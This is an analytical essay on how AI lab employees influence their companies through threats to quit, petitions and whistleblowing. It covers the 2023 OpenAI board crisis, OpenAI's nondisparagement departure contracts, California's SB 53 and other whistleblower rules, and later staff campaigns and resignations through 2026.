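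Money mattered too, because employees were in the middle of selling shares to investors led by Thrive Capital, at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Fortune (2023) described the deal as "as good as dead" without Altman. Thrive implied that it would complete the purchase only if he returned, according to *The problem with OpenAI is Sam himself*. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023) cites an employee who told Business Insider that Altman was "not the best CEO" but that "millions and millions of dollars" were at stake. After Altman returned, The Information reported that the sale of up to $1 billion of shares, and possibly more, was on again.

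Employees' shares normally gave them a reason to stay at OpenAI. The board's decision threatened the value of those shares whether or not an employee resigned, so employees had much less to lose by leaving and a financial reason to sign the letter. Each departure would also have made the company less valuable to those who stayed.

Some employees told Business Insider that they had felt pressure to sign, which is easy to believe because the letter listed names. By the end, 737 of 770 people had signed and Altman might soon be running the company again, so the last few signatories may have thought it riskier to be missing from the list than to be on it. The 96% figure therefore probably overstates how many people were prepared to resign. The 500 or so who signed before the outcome looked likely are better evidence, because they took a risk.

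Rosie Campbell, a signatory who worked on preparing for the risks of advanced AI, told the jury that she signed because she feared OpenAI's employees would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. SarkariForms quoted her as calling Altman's return "the best way for OpenAI to not disintegrate", so her signature is weak evidence of her opinion of him.

Nobody polled the signatories, so how much each motive counted is a guess. The share sale and the fear that the company would collapse probably led the most people to sign, because both affected nearly everyone, whatever their opinion of Altman.

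### Whether the threat changed the decision

The timing is consistent with the letter having influenced the board. Altman's advisers, Microsoft and other investors all wanted him back over the weekend, but on Sunday night the directors turned him down and hired Shear. The letter came out on Monday, and the board agreed to bring him back on Tuesday.

The board had been discussing Altman's return before the letter appeared. Altman texted Murati overnight to ask why the directors had been "saying all weekend they wanted me back". Employees had also been threatening to resign since the dismissal, so the directors presumably had a walkout in mind during those talks, even before the letter gave the number and names of those making the threat.

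Murati at first doubted that the letter would work. When Altman asked whether it was time to send it, she told him that it "wouldn't matter", because the directors "don't care if everyone quits" and only wanted to keep him away from artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match human thinking. Early on Monday, she texted Scott that they were "close to having the board resign" and that Sutskever had signed.

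After Sutskever changed his mind, three directors who had voted for the dismissal remained, and the board did not give way immediately when the letter came out. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) reported afterward that talks would resume the next morning.

The best evidence about motive comes from Sutskever, who said at the trial that he had voted to reinstate Altman because he feared the instability would destroy OpenAI. "It was a Hail Mary," he added, meaning a desperate last attempt (Piedmont Exedra, 2026). In his deposition, he recalled a meeting at which executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied, roughly, that it would be consistent. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which he would agree with her, but he didn't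 think these qualified.

Toner seems to have estimated the employer's dependence (L in the exit-voice game) to be much lower than Sutskever did. If all four directors had shared her view, they might not have yielded even if they were certain of a mass resignation.

Sutskever's account has limits. He still had a financial interest in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his lawyers. He gave only his own reasons, and the other three may have had different ones. "Instability" also covers investors withdrawing their money as well as researchers resigning.

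#### Microsoft's part in it

Microsoft and the other investors had strong means of pressing for the reversal without the staff's help. OpenAI ran on Microsoft's computers, Microsoft could veto major changes to the company's structure, and Thrive could call off the share purchase. But none of them could vote out a director. The most damaging thing Microsoft could do was hire OpenAI's employees, and that would work only if the employees agreed to come.

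The employees needed somewhere to go together. They had other choices, including Salesforce, whose chief executive, Marc Benioff, was trying to recruit them (Jones, 2023, *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent*). But without Microsoft's offer, they would probably have scattered. Murati worried about this on the Monday morning, when she asked Nadella for a public statement of support so that "we don't lose researchers to Demis or Elon", meaning Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk, who had his own AI company. Nadella had the same worry, and testified that he wanted to "hang onto the band that created all this technology" (Field and Lopatto, 2026).

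It makes little sense to credit Altman's return to the staff or Microsoft alone, because Microsoft's job offer made the staff's threat much stronger but would have achieved nothing if nobody had wanted to leave. Microsoft did well whether or not the staff left, as Meyer (2023) argued in *The OpenAI outcome is pretty ideal for Microsoft* on the morning after Altman's return. Staff whose protest a large investor disliked could not expect such help.

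#### How many would have moved

Probably far fewer than 737 people would have gone to Microsoft. A former employee told Business Insider that the threat was "sort of a bluff that ultimately worked". Staff considered Microsoft slow and bureaucratic, and one of them doubted that it would pay for the shares they would lose.

However, employees who didn't want to work at Microsoft may still have been willing to leave OpenAI. According to DailyAI, insiders said employees were ready to leave, but for other AI start-ups. The directors also had to judge the threat before knowing how many people would leave, and Brockman and Pachocki had already resigned on the first day without waiting to see who would follow. If only one in four signatories had left, OpenAI would have lost more than 180 people. A board that feared this had good reason to give way even if it suspected that most signatories were bluffing.

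Over the weekend the directors looked for an alternative and discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over the combined company. Sutskever testified that he was very unhappy about the idea and that the other directors were much more supportive. Anthropic's leaders sounded excited but raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost immediately. The board might have held out if it had had new managers and several hundred researchers ready to step in.

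The evidence makes it very likely that Altman would not have returned that week if the staff had been willing to stay without him. Few other claims about the power of AI researchers are supported by as much sworn testimony.

### The board as the target

The staff defeated the board, whose job was to restrain the company. OpenAI's independent directors held no shares in it, so that money wouldn't influence their judgement. In the clearest success of a threat to quit at a frontier laboratory, staff therefore overrode a safeguard, and whether that counts for or against such threats depends on how good the board's decision was.

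The case for the staff starts with how the directors removed Altman. Toner testified that neither Altman nor Brockman was given a chance to tell his side, and that the directors did not pull their personnel files. They did not consult any investors or customers. Sutskever had relied on Murati for most of his memo and hadn't spoken to several of the people it named. When the lawyers asked why not, he said it "didn't occur" to him. He thought the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced, and said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". On this reading, hundreds of people who knew the company well stopped a handful of directors from wrecking it over complaints the directors had barely checked.

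On the other reading, the complaints were serious and the staff prevented anyone from acting on them. Piedmont Exedra reported that McCauley testified that Altman had resisted oversight and lied, and that "we had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". She and Toner had learned about ChatGPT's release from screenshots on social media. Sutskever had accused Altman in his memo of creating an environment "not conducive to the development of safe artificial general intelligence". Murati later told Farrow and Marantz that everything she had shared with the board was accurate. If the directors couldn't rely on what Altman told them, they couldn't judge whether his company was developing AI safely, and dismissing him was the main power they had.

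Both readings can be true, since the directors may have had good reasons and still have handled the dismissal terribly. But the staff demanded that every director leave, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they were only correcting a bad process. Shear asked for evidence and threatened to resign if he didn't get it. If 700 employees had asked for the same thing, the directors would have had to explain themselves, and they would have kept their authority if the explanation was good.

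The employees also had a financial interest, as they were hoping to sell up to $1 billion of OpenAI shares within weeks. Their threat gave them control over who should run the company, a decision that for five days had belonged to independent directors who held no shares. This doesn't prove that the employees chose badly, and some of them, like Campbell, were thinking about safety, but OpenAI's founders had tried to prevent this conflict of interest.

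The safeguard may already have been weak, because the board controlled the company but could not stop its staff from leaving. If the directors had refused to give way, Altman and much of his staff could have built the same systems at Microsoft, which already had a licence to OpenAI's technology and answered to its shareholders. A director who cared only about safety could reasonably have preferred that Altman return to OpenAI under a new nonprofit board.

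Schloetzer, a governance scholar, told Fortune (2023) that splitting up OpenAI's talent would reduce the pace of innovation. A director who thought AI was advancing too quickly might have seen that as a reason to refuse the staff's demands. Microsoft's offer to hire the whole staff weakened this argument, because most of the team might have stayed together there.

Researchers who can easily change jobs may restrain a reckless chief executive by threatening to quit, but a popular chief executive can use the same threat against his board. The outcome depends partly on whom the staff believe. OpenAI's directors gave employees one vague sentence about candour and left Altman to tell them the rest. A board that expects to need its staff's support in such a dispute would have to share much more of its evidence early on.

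### What lasted of the settlement

Altman returned as chief executive, but he and the staff did not get everything they had asked for. D'Angelo stayed on the board, Hurd was not appointed to it, and Altman did not rejoin it. The departing directors insisted on an outside investigation into the allegations against Altman and pressed for a new board independent enough to oversee the investigation.

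The board's independence was doubtful from the start, because Altman helped choose its members. He texted Nadella to propose Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo as directors, with Taylor to handle the investigation. Nadella and Scott commented on other candidates and rejected at least one. Sutskever, however, testified that he had no reason to doubt that Taylor and Summers were independent.

The law firm WilmerHale carried out the investigation. Fortune (2024) reported that in March 2024 OpenAI published a summary in which the firm attributed the dismissal to "a breakdown in trust" between Altman and the previous board, and that Altman regained his board seat. The summary was about 800 words long, and there was no written report. Shivon Zilis, a former board member, testified that she was most concerned that the firm did not tell the public what had really happened.

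The changes to the board's membership lasted longer than the limits on Altman. Taylor was still chairing the nonprofit in May 2026. Summers resigned in November 2025, after revelations about his correspondence with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Campbell testified that the directors who joined after the crisis lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the ones they replaced.

In October 2025 OpenAI completed a restructuring that left Microsoft with about 27% of the business and removed the cap on its returns. Nadella conceded at the trial that Microsoft now held a larger stake than the nonprofit. Regulators approved the restructuring, and it came two years after the letter, so it would be wrong to blame the signatories for it. But Toner and McCauley, who might have questioned it most closely, were no longer on the board to vote on it.

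## OpenAI's departure contracts and the cost of speaking after leaving

For years, OpenAI's departure papers had contained a nondisparagement clause, a promise never to criticise the company. People who refused to sign risked losing shares they had already earned. Few outsiders knew this, because the papers also forbade anyone who signed them to reveal that they existed. If OpenAI's employees had carried out their threat to leave in November 2023, the company would presumably have asked each of them to make the same promise.

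The journalist Kelsey Piper (2024) exposed the practice on May 17 in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's team on controlling future superhuman AI, resigned that same week.

### How the contracts worked

Employees held their stake in OpenAI as units in a holding company. Vox obtained the holding company's incorporation documents for a second article by Piper, published on May 22. Under one clause, departing employees would lose their vested units if they did not sign a "general release" within 60 days. A general release is ordinarily a promise not to sue over anything that happened during the job, so a new employee who read the clause would have had little reason to expect a ban on criticism.

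The release that OpenAI sent to people who left went much further. To keep the units they had already earned, they had to agree not to disparage the company for the rest of their lives and to keep the terms of the agreement confidential "now and forever". According to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong that quoted the contract, anyone who broke these promises would owe OpenAI "all damages" it might incur.

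The researcher with $4 million in promised shares who resigns after two years gives up the unvested half, as she would almost anywhere. At OpenAI, keeping the vested $2 million also depended on her signing the departure contract. If she signed and later criticised the company, she could lose that money and owe damages.

A departing employee might have had only a week to decide whether to sign. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the departure papers expired after seven days, although the incorporation documents allowed 60. One person asked for another week and met resistance. Another asked for two more weeks, and an OpenAI representative replied that not signing "could impact your equity".

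Most departing employees signed the agreement. When one refused the first version and hired a lawyer, OpenAI dropped its threat to cancel his units but told him he would not be able to sell them in future tender offers, which could have left him with valuable equity he could not cash in. The incorporation documents gave OpenAI absolute discretion over who could take part in these sales and let it reduce the vested holdings of anyone it dismissed to zero.

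### What the executives said they knew

OpenAI first responded that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Piper's sources understood this to be a change of policy. When she asked a spokesperson whether it was, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

Altman apologised publicly on May 18. He admitted that the departure papers had contained a provision about cancelling equity, repeated that OpenAI had never used it, and wrote that "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that "the team did catch this ~month ago".

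The documents in Piper's second article made this hard to accept. Altman had signed the incorporation documents in April 2023, and all three signatures on the page were his. Kwon had signed a separation letter plainly stating that departing employees had to sign a release to keep their units. The chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, had signed the secret agreement.

Altman may have signed the document without reading it, so his signature doesn't prove that he knew about the threat. Kwon can less easily claim he didn't know, because the letter he signed stated the threat explicitly. Fortune (2025) reported that Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to Anthropic, later declared in a court filing that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew. Markov was working for a competitor by then and made the declaration in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, but he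 had been an OpenAI employee and made the accusation under his own name.

### The employee who refused

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher and resigned two years later, after "losing confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time of AGI". He refused to sign OpenAI's departure contract. TIME put the equity he stood to lose at about $2 million, and he estimated that it was at least 85% of his family's net worth.

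He said he wanted to be able to criticise the company later, though he wasn't yet sure what he would want to say. He still owed OpenAI the ordinary confidentiality he had promised when he joined, so the $2 million would have bought him only the freedom to give opinions and discuss what was already public, which others understandably thought a bad bargain.

The secrecy clause bound only people who had signed it, so his refusal also left him free to warn the next person to leave, which hundreds of former employees could not do. That freedom was probably worth more than anything he could have said about OpenAI's research. In Granovetter's threshold model, he had a threshold of zero, meaning he would act even if no one else had. Because of the clause, the others could not see how many people were unhappy.

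Within a week of Piper's first article, OpenAI promised to remove nondisparagement clauses from its standard departure papers and to release former employees from existing ones. It also told them that it would not cancel their vested units "regardless of whether you executed the agreement", so Kokotajlo presumably kept his.

This is a clear case of a laboratory changing its behaviour after a former employee spoke out, but much weaker evidence that threatening to quit works. Vox's sources described a "firestorm" inside the company, and executives may well have worried about losing people. However, the company was also getting terrible press, and nobody is known to have threatened to resign over the contracts.

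### Who got released

OpenAI did not release former employees from mutual nondisparagement agreements, in which the company had also promised not to criticise them. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) therefore described the release as covering a majority of past employees. In a comment on the LessWrong post, Piper wrote that the exception applied to Sutskever and probably to the leaders of Anthropic who had come from OpenAI. These few people may be the ones whose criticism would have mattered most.

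The post estimated that more than 500 people might have signed, but only five had publicly confirmed their release when it appeared. Public confirmations are a poor guide to how many people OpenAI released. One former employee said the company's email had freed him to criticise OpenAI but not to disclose that the agreement had existed, so he kept quiet until he had written back to ask for permission. Others presumably had nothing critical to say, or didn't want to join a public row. Piper had spoken to about half a dozen people before the change, and all of them later told her that OpenAI had released them. She knew of nobody who had signed after 2019 and not received the email, apart from those with mutual agreements.

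Some doubts about the release remained. Another former employee pointed out that the original contract allowed changes only in writing signed by both parties, which made the legal status of an email uncertain. OpenAI also did not promise that critics could take part in tender offers. It said only that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work" and that it didn't expect this to change.

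People with unsold shares still have reason to stay on good terms with the company. In July 2026, Ho, a former OpenAI researcher who had just founded a company, told Fortune (2026) that his locked-up OpenAI equity was a "huge proportion of my net worth" and that he was stressed about what would happen to it. He didn't say that this affected what he was willing to say about OpenAI, but such worries probably affect what some former employees say.

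### What silence does to the threat

In the exit-voice game, a researcher's objection succeeds only if her gain from leaving (E) is above 0 and her employer's gain from keeping her (L) is above 1. A nondisparagement clause can lower both E and L.

Suppose a researcher who leaves would lose 0.2 in pay but gain 0.1 from no longer taking part in something she thinks is wrong, and 0.3 from being free to warn the public. Her net gain from leaving, E, is 0.2, so she can credibly threaten to leave. If she has to sign away the right to warn anyone when she leaves, E falls to −0.1 and her employer can ignore her threat. She could refuse to sign, but few people would give up $2 million in vested shares for a freedom they value at 0.3.

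Her colleague would leave with or without the clause. The company would lose work worth 0.8 if he left, and another 0.5 if he explained his reasons in public. Without the clause, L is 1.3 and the company gives way to his objection. The clause keeps him from speaking, which lowers L to 0.8, so the company lets him go.

The clause could discourage employees from threatening to leave only if they knew about it before resigning, and many people at OpenAI didn't. They received the papers after they had resigned, when they could no longer use that threat. But the clause could limit the harm departures did to OpenAI even if only the company knew about it in advance. So the secret clause probably did more to limit that harm than to discourage threats to leave.

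The contracts also kept information from the people who stayed. If five researchers resign over the same decision and none can say so, a sixth may assume they left for better offers. The contracts may even have mattered in November 2023, when staff had to judge the board's complaints about Altman with very little evidence. Former employees who had worked closely with him could have said whether the complaints matched their experience, but most would have risked their shares by doing so. Nobody knows how many would have spoken up or which side they would have supported.

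The clause may have mattered less than this suggests. One former employee who had signed it commented under the LessWrong post that fear of financial penalties had never affected any decision, and that the clause had seemed too absurd to cover reasonable, factual criticism. The same person thought three other things did more to keep people quiet. Confidentiality agreements already covered anything they had seen inside a laboratory. The laboratories could punish critics informally, for instance by collaborating less with them or making life harder for their friends who still worked there. And many researchers wanted to be neutral experts rather than campaigners.

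This person had sold all their OpenAI shares the year before, and the clause may have mattered more to people who still held theirs. But the point about confidentiality seems right, and it limits what OpenAI's reversal achieved. A researcher who leaves today can say she no longer trusts the company, but she may not be able to describe the test result that changed her mind.

### Whether a court would have enforced the terms

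OpenAI might well have lost in court. A contract normally requires each side to give something, and OpenAI was offering departing employees only what they had already earned. OpenAI could have replied that the units had always depended on a release, but it would have had to persuade a judge that "general release" covered a lifelong ban on criticism. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to claw back vested equity was "egregious and unusual". The former employee who had sold their shares had since received legal advice that the whole agreement was unlikely to be enforceable.

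California's general whistleblower law already protected employees who reported lawbreaking to the government and prohibited company policies that prevented such reports, as the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, has pointed out. But Kokotajlo was not worried about a crime.

Few departing employees would have wanted to test whether the agreement was enforceable. Someone who wrongly assumed it wasn't faced unlimited damages and the loss of most of her savings, and she might have had seven days to find a lawyer. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher once covered by the clause, argued that the company would have looked extremely bad if it had ever enforced the agreement, so its effect depended on how constrained each person felt. OpenAI could also exclude someone from a tender offer without going to court, and she would have had to sue to challenge the decision.

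### The "Right to Warn" letter and the complaint to the regulator

On June 4, 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, eleven of them from OpenAI, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked the companies to drop nondisparagement agreements that cover concerns about risk, and to stop using vested shares to punish critics. They also called for a way to raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and for a culture in which staff could criticise their employer openly as long as they protected trade secrets.

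The signatories' last and most ambitious demand was that companies not retaliate against staff who published confidential information about risks after other routes had failed. They accepted that once an adequate anonymous process existed, staff should use it first, but thought that until then staff should be free to go to the public.

The letter's signatories wrote that existing law wasn't enough because ordinary whistleblower protections concern illegal activity, and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

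All four current OpenAI employees who signed did so anonymously. Seven months earlier, more than 700 of their colleagues had threatened to quit in a letter they signed by name. The contrast suggests that employees find it much easier to challenge a board on behalf of management than to challenge management, although the earlier signers were also supporting a popular chief executive and had safety in numbers.

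In July 2024, one or more anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees (ABC News, *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*). The relevant provision, Rule 21F-17, prohibits impeding anyone from reporting a possible securities violation to the SEC. Senator Chuck Grassley (2024) then wrote to Altman asking for the revised contracts and a record of every employee request since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities.

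No public case against OpenAI appears to have followed. The SEC has since brought fewer cases under the rule, according to *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), a review by the law firm Debevoise. But it still enforces the rule, and has fined the shoe retailer Foot Locker for separation agreements that made former staff give up any whistleblower award, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026). A laboratory that copied OpenAI's old contract would still take a legal risk.

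### Other laboratories

There is much less evidence about other companies' contracts. One researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Google's parent, Alphabet, reported having no nondisparagement agreement with either, only a time-limited promise to Alphabet not to recruit former colleagues.

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, acknowledged in July 2024 that some of the company's severance agreements had included nondisparagement clauses. He said that the company was removing them and would not enforce old ones against people who raised safety concerns. That October, Anthropic added a promise to its Responsible Scaling Policy, its published safety rules, that no such clause would prevent staff from raising safety concerns or disclosing that the clause existed. OpenAI had threatened to take away what departing employees already owned, whereas someone who turned down Anthropic's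 severance was no worse off than if the company had offered none.

Financial ties can discourage criticism even when no contract clause forbids it. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, before any of his shares had vested, and told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation.

### What the law protects

California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, was the first American state law to give special protection to whistleblowers at frontier laboratories. It matters mainly because it protects people who report some dangers even when no law has been broken. The table compares it with the other rules an AI researcher might rely on.

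| Rule | Whom it protects | What they may report | Lawful but worrying conduct left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's general whistleblower law | Any employee | Suspected violations of any law | All of it |
| SB 53's additional protection | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk" | Anything below a high threshold of harm |
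| New York's existing law | Employees and contractors | Violations, and substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety | Concerns too general to count as a specific danger |
| SEC Rule 21F-17 | Anyone | Possible securities violations, to the SEC | All of it |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (federal bill) | Current and former employees and contractors | Violations of federal rules, and substantial and specific dangers from AI | Concerns too general to count as a specific danger |
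| EU whistleblower directive | Workers, contractors, former staff and some relatives | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act | Nearly all of it |

Under section 1107 of the California Labor Code, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape its developer's or user's control. The definition therefore excludes a cyberattack that a person directs, however large. It also seems to exclude a chatbot that harms hundreds of people one at a time.

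The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* argues that the law's most useful effect may be indirect. Large laboratories must publish a safety framework and follow it, so breaking it is now illegal, and any employee can report a violation. If a laboratory's framework requires a safety test before every release and executives skip the test, an engineer on any team can go to California's attorney general. But if executives first remove the test from the framework and publish a justification, they have complied. Only an employee responsible for safety incidents can then object, and only with reasonable cause to believe that the missing test creates a specific danger on the scale of 50 casualties.

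It isn't clear who those employees are. The institute thought courts might include most people who work on safety or information security, or only a small team. Earlier drafts of the bill had also covered contractors and board members. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) had recommended clear whistleblower protections to make the companies more transparent. Sunny Gandhi, whose organisation Encode AI co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrower version to the San Francisco Public Press. He said that if too many people had protection, more of them might use it unfairly against the companies, which also wanted to protect their trade secrets. That is a reasonable worry about people publishing secrets, but it seems a weaker reason to deny a contractor the right to tell the attorney general about a catastrophic danger.

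The San Francisco Public Press also reported that the law protects people mostly after harm has occurred. This seems too pessimistic, because a covered employee can report a danger she reasonably believes exists, though she may struggle to show that it is large enough.

SB 53 deals with part of the problem that OpenAI's contracts exposed. Frontier developers may not make or enforce a contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected report, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). But the law doesn't mention clawing back shares, and the state can fine a developer at most $10,000 for retaliation. The threat of an employee suing for damages is a stronger deterrent, but she would have to be willing to spend years fighting a very rich company.

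The federal bill, which Grassley introduced in May 2025, would help more people. OnLabor, a labour-law blog, noted that it covers former employees and isn't limited to frontier developers. However, the retaliation claims for AI staff listed in Debevoise's March 2026 legal review still rested on state statutes. Those claims could become less secure because a December 2025 presidential order directed the US attorney general to sue to overturn state AI laws. Transparency International U.S. (2025) and other groups had warned that month that overriding state law would endanger whistleblowers.

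The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It also protects some people who go public, for example when the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent. This is an advantage over SB 53, but it mainly helps laboratory employees in Europe, and most of the laboratories' researchers are in California. Google DeepMind's headquarters are in London, outside the EU.

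Kokotajlo's reason for leaving would probably not have qualified under any of these rules. He had lost confidence in how OpenAI would behave in future, which is neither a violation nor a specific danger, and he wanted to be able to say so publicly.

SB 53 protects reports to the attorney general, federal authorities, managers and colleagues with the power to investigate, but not reports to journalists or other staff. Large laboratories must provide an anonymous internal channel and tell their boards every quarter what has come through it, so directors should at least hear the concerns. But the bill exempts covered employees' reports from public records requests, and the attorney general has no clear mandate to act on a danger that breaks no law. A researcher could therefore resign and make a fully protected report without her former colleagues learning why she left.

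## Resignations and staff campaigns at AI laboratories, 2018 to 2026

The best-known early campaign by AI workers took place at Google. In 2018 thousands of employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to help the Pentagon analyse drone footage with AI, and about a dozen resigned over it. Google let the contract lapse in 2019. Lovely pointed out in *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak* that the data company Palantir took over the work. The Pentagon later used Anthropic's AI for classified work through Maven.

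Google did what the staff asked, but the Pentagon still got its system. Losing a dozen people mattered little because Google could easily replace them, but their resignations may have mattered more as a sign of how many others might follow. Google was also getting bad press over a contract that was small by its standards, which made it easier to give way.

Anthropic's founders quit OpenAI in 2021 to start their own company. They aren't known to have threatened beforehand to quit unless a particular decision was reversed, but they gave everyone who stayed a rival to go to. One of them, Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, thinks this puts pressure on the whole industry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that many recruits join because of a responsible practice Anthropic is known for. He asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down that this practice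 was the reason. Once a few have, he wrote, the other companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in it.

In this version of exit, the researcher never joins, so she has no shares to lose. The mechanism is plausible, but Amodei named no practice that had spread this way, and he is not a neutral witness. Someone who had received these messages at a rival would be a better witness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, liked the idea but worried that candidates might cite a practice to seem a good fit for Anthropic, which would give the other company a false impression of what recruits care about.

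### The campaign over Brockman's donations

Greg Brockman walked out of OpenAI with Altman in 2023 but had returned as its president by the time he and his wife promised $50 million to Leading the Future. This super PAC, a political committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates, aimed to get pro-AI candidates elected in the 2026 midterms, according to *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026). It campaigned against candidates who wanted stricter regulation of AI or a halt to new data centres.

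Brockman, OpenAI's president, wanted Alex Bores, a New York congressional candidate who defended the right of states to pass AI safety laws, to lose his June primary. Pho and Waldron (2026) reported in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* that the OpenAI employees who donated the most gave hundreds of thousands of dollars to Bores and groups backing him. Anthropic's staff and executives also supported Bores's side, so OpenAI's dissenters had more in common politically with the leaders of their main competitor than with their own president.

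On June 1, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, gave employees a preview of a blog post about the company's views on AI policy. That month, staff objected internally to Brockman's funding of the committee, and one warned that researchers would go to Anthropic. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) uses internal Slack messages to describe the dispute.

Brockman had paid $25 million by then and never paid the other half. He told staff he had no plans to pay it and called the matter "so much of a distraction" (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*).

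The headline's "forced" is stronger than the evidence supports, although the decision did change after a warning about departures. Nearly four months passed between the objections and the news that Brockman had backed out, whereas in November 2023 the board gave way within two days of the staff letter. During those months the committee attracted intense public criticism, and one source said Brockman had concerns of his own. His word "distraction" could refer to anger from staff, the public or both.

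The warning was also an unusual threat because the employee was predicting what other people would do, so nobody could discredit the threat by asking whether she had an offer herself. The prediction was believable because Anthropic was a strong competitor whose politics these researchers already shared, so they would have given up little by moving there. The people who left OpenAI in 2021 to found Anthropic had unintentionally made a threat by their former colleagues more credible five years later.

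Probably the staff's objections contributed to Brockman's decision, and probably they would not have been enough without the public criticism. It also helped that so little was at stake for OpenAI. In the exit-voice game the employer gained 1 from the disputed decision. If it gains g instead, and thinks there is a probability p that the staff will leave, it should give way when

p × L > g,

where L is still what it gains by keeping them. Suppose the researchers who might move to Anthropic are worth $200 million to OpenAI, and Brockman thinks there is a 10% chance of losing them. Ignoring them then has an expected cost of $20 million. That would be enough to stop a donation worth $5 million to the company. It would do nothing to delay a model worth $1 billion, and even certain departures wouldn't.

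#### Regulation, and three dismissals

In *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026), researchers and other employees also said they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. The company backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, a California bill that would require independent audits.

OpenAI disputed this, and a spokesperson said the company welcomed internal debate but ultimately based its policies on what it saw in its own technology. Sources close to the laboratories gave Curi another explanation, that executives had concluded some regulation was coming and wanted to shape it.

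Two outsiders thought the staff had influence. An investor in OpenAI said that AI chief executives have to embrace regulation to retain top researchers. A source close to the Trump administration, unhappy about OpenAI's change of position, complained that its researchers had "neutered" the company. Neither was present for OpenAI's discussions, and the second had a reason to make its leaders look weak. But they were on opposite sides of the argument and described the same pressure, which makes the staff's account more believable.

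On October 1, 2026, the day after the New York Times reported that Brockman was abandoning his pledge, OpenAI dismissed three employees. It accused them of mishandling sensitive information and said they had broken the "deep level of trust" needed to keep its systems safe. Curi took the dismissals as a sign that the company would tolerate only limited dissent. Laboratories have to protect their secrets, and the accusation may be entirely fair. But colleagues can't easily check it, and some may conclude that objecting has become riskier. In the exit-voice game, that would raise c, the cost of speaking up, whatever OpenAI intended.

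### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon made no demand before he left Anthropic in September 2026. He was 27 and worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from large amounts of data. He had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before the vesting date. He had previously spent longer at OpenAI, where he still had equity. He was leaving the industry, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

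He wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". Anthropic's staff, he wrote, understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed that no competitor would act as responsibly (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). He told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he expected that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners or skip steps in its oversight.

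Coxon's case was very different from the one at OpenAI. He was not trying to reverse a particular decision, and Anthropic, with thousands of employees, could manage without someone who had joined in the summer. If he influenced Anthropic, he did so through the public and his former colleagues.

Coxon reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with him and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development. Forlini (2026) complained in *Fortune* that Coxon had frightened everyone without telling them what to do about it. This is a bit harsh, since one of Coxon's posts said a solution might require a temporary ban on improving what models can do. But ordinary readers can't impose such a ban, and he didn't say how anyone would.

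Within a day, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to have the goals their developers intend), replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that more senior employees were more concerned, and that developers carried on because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

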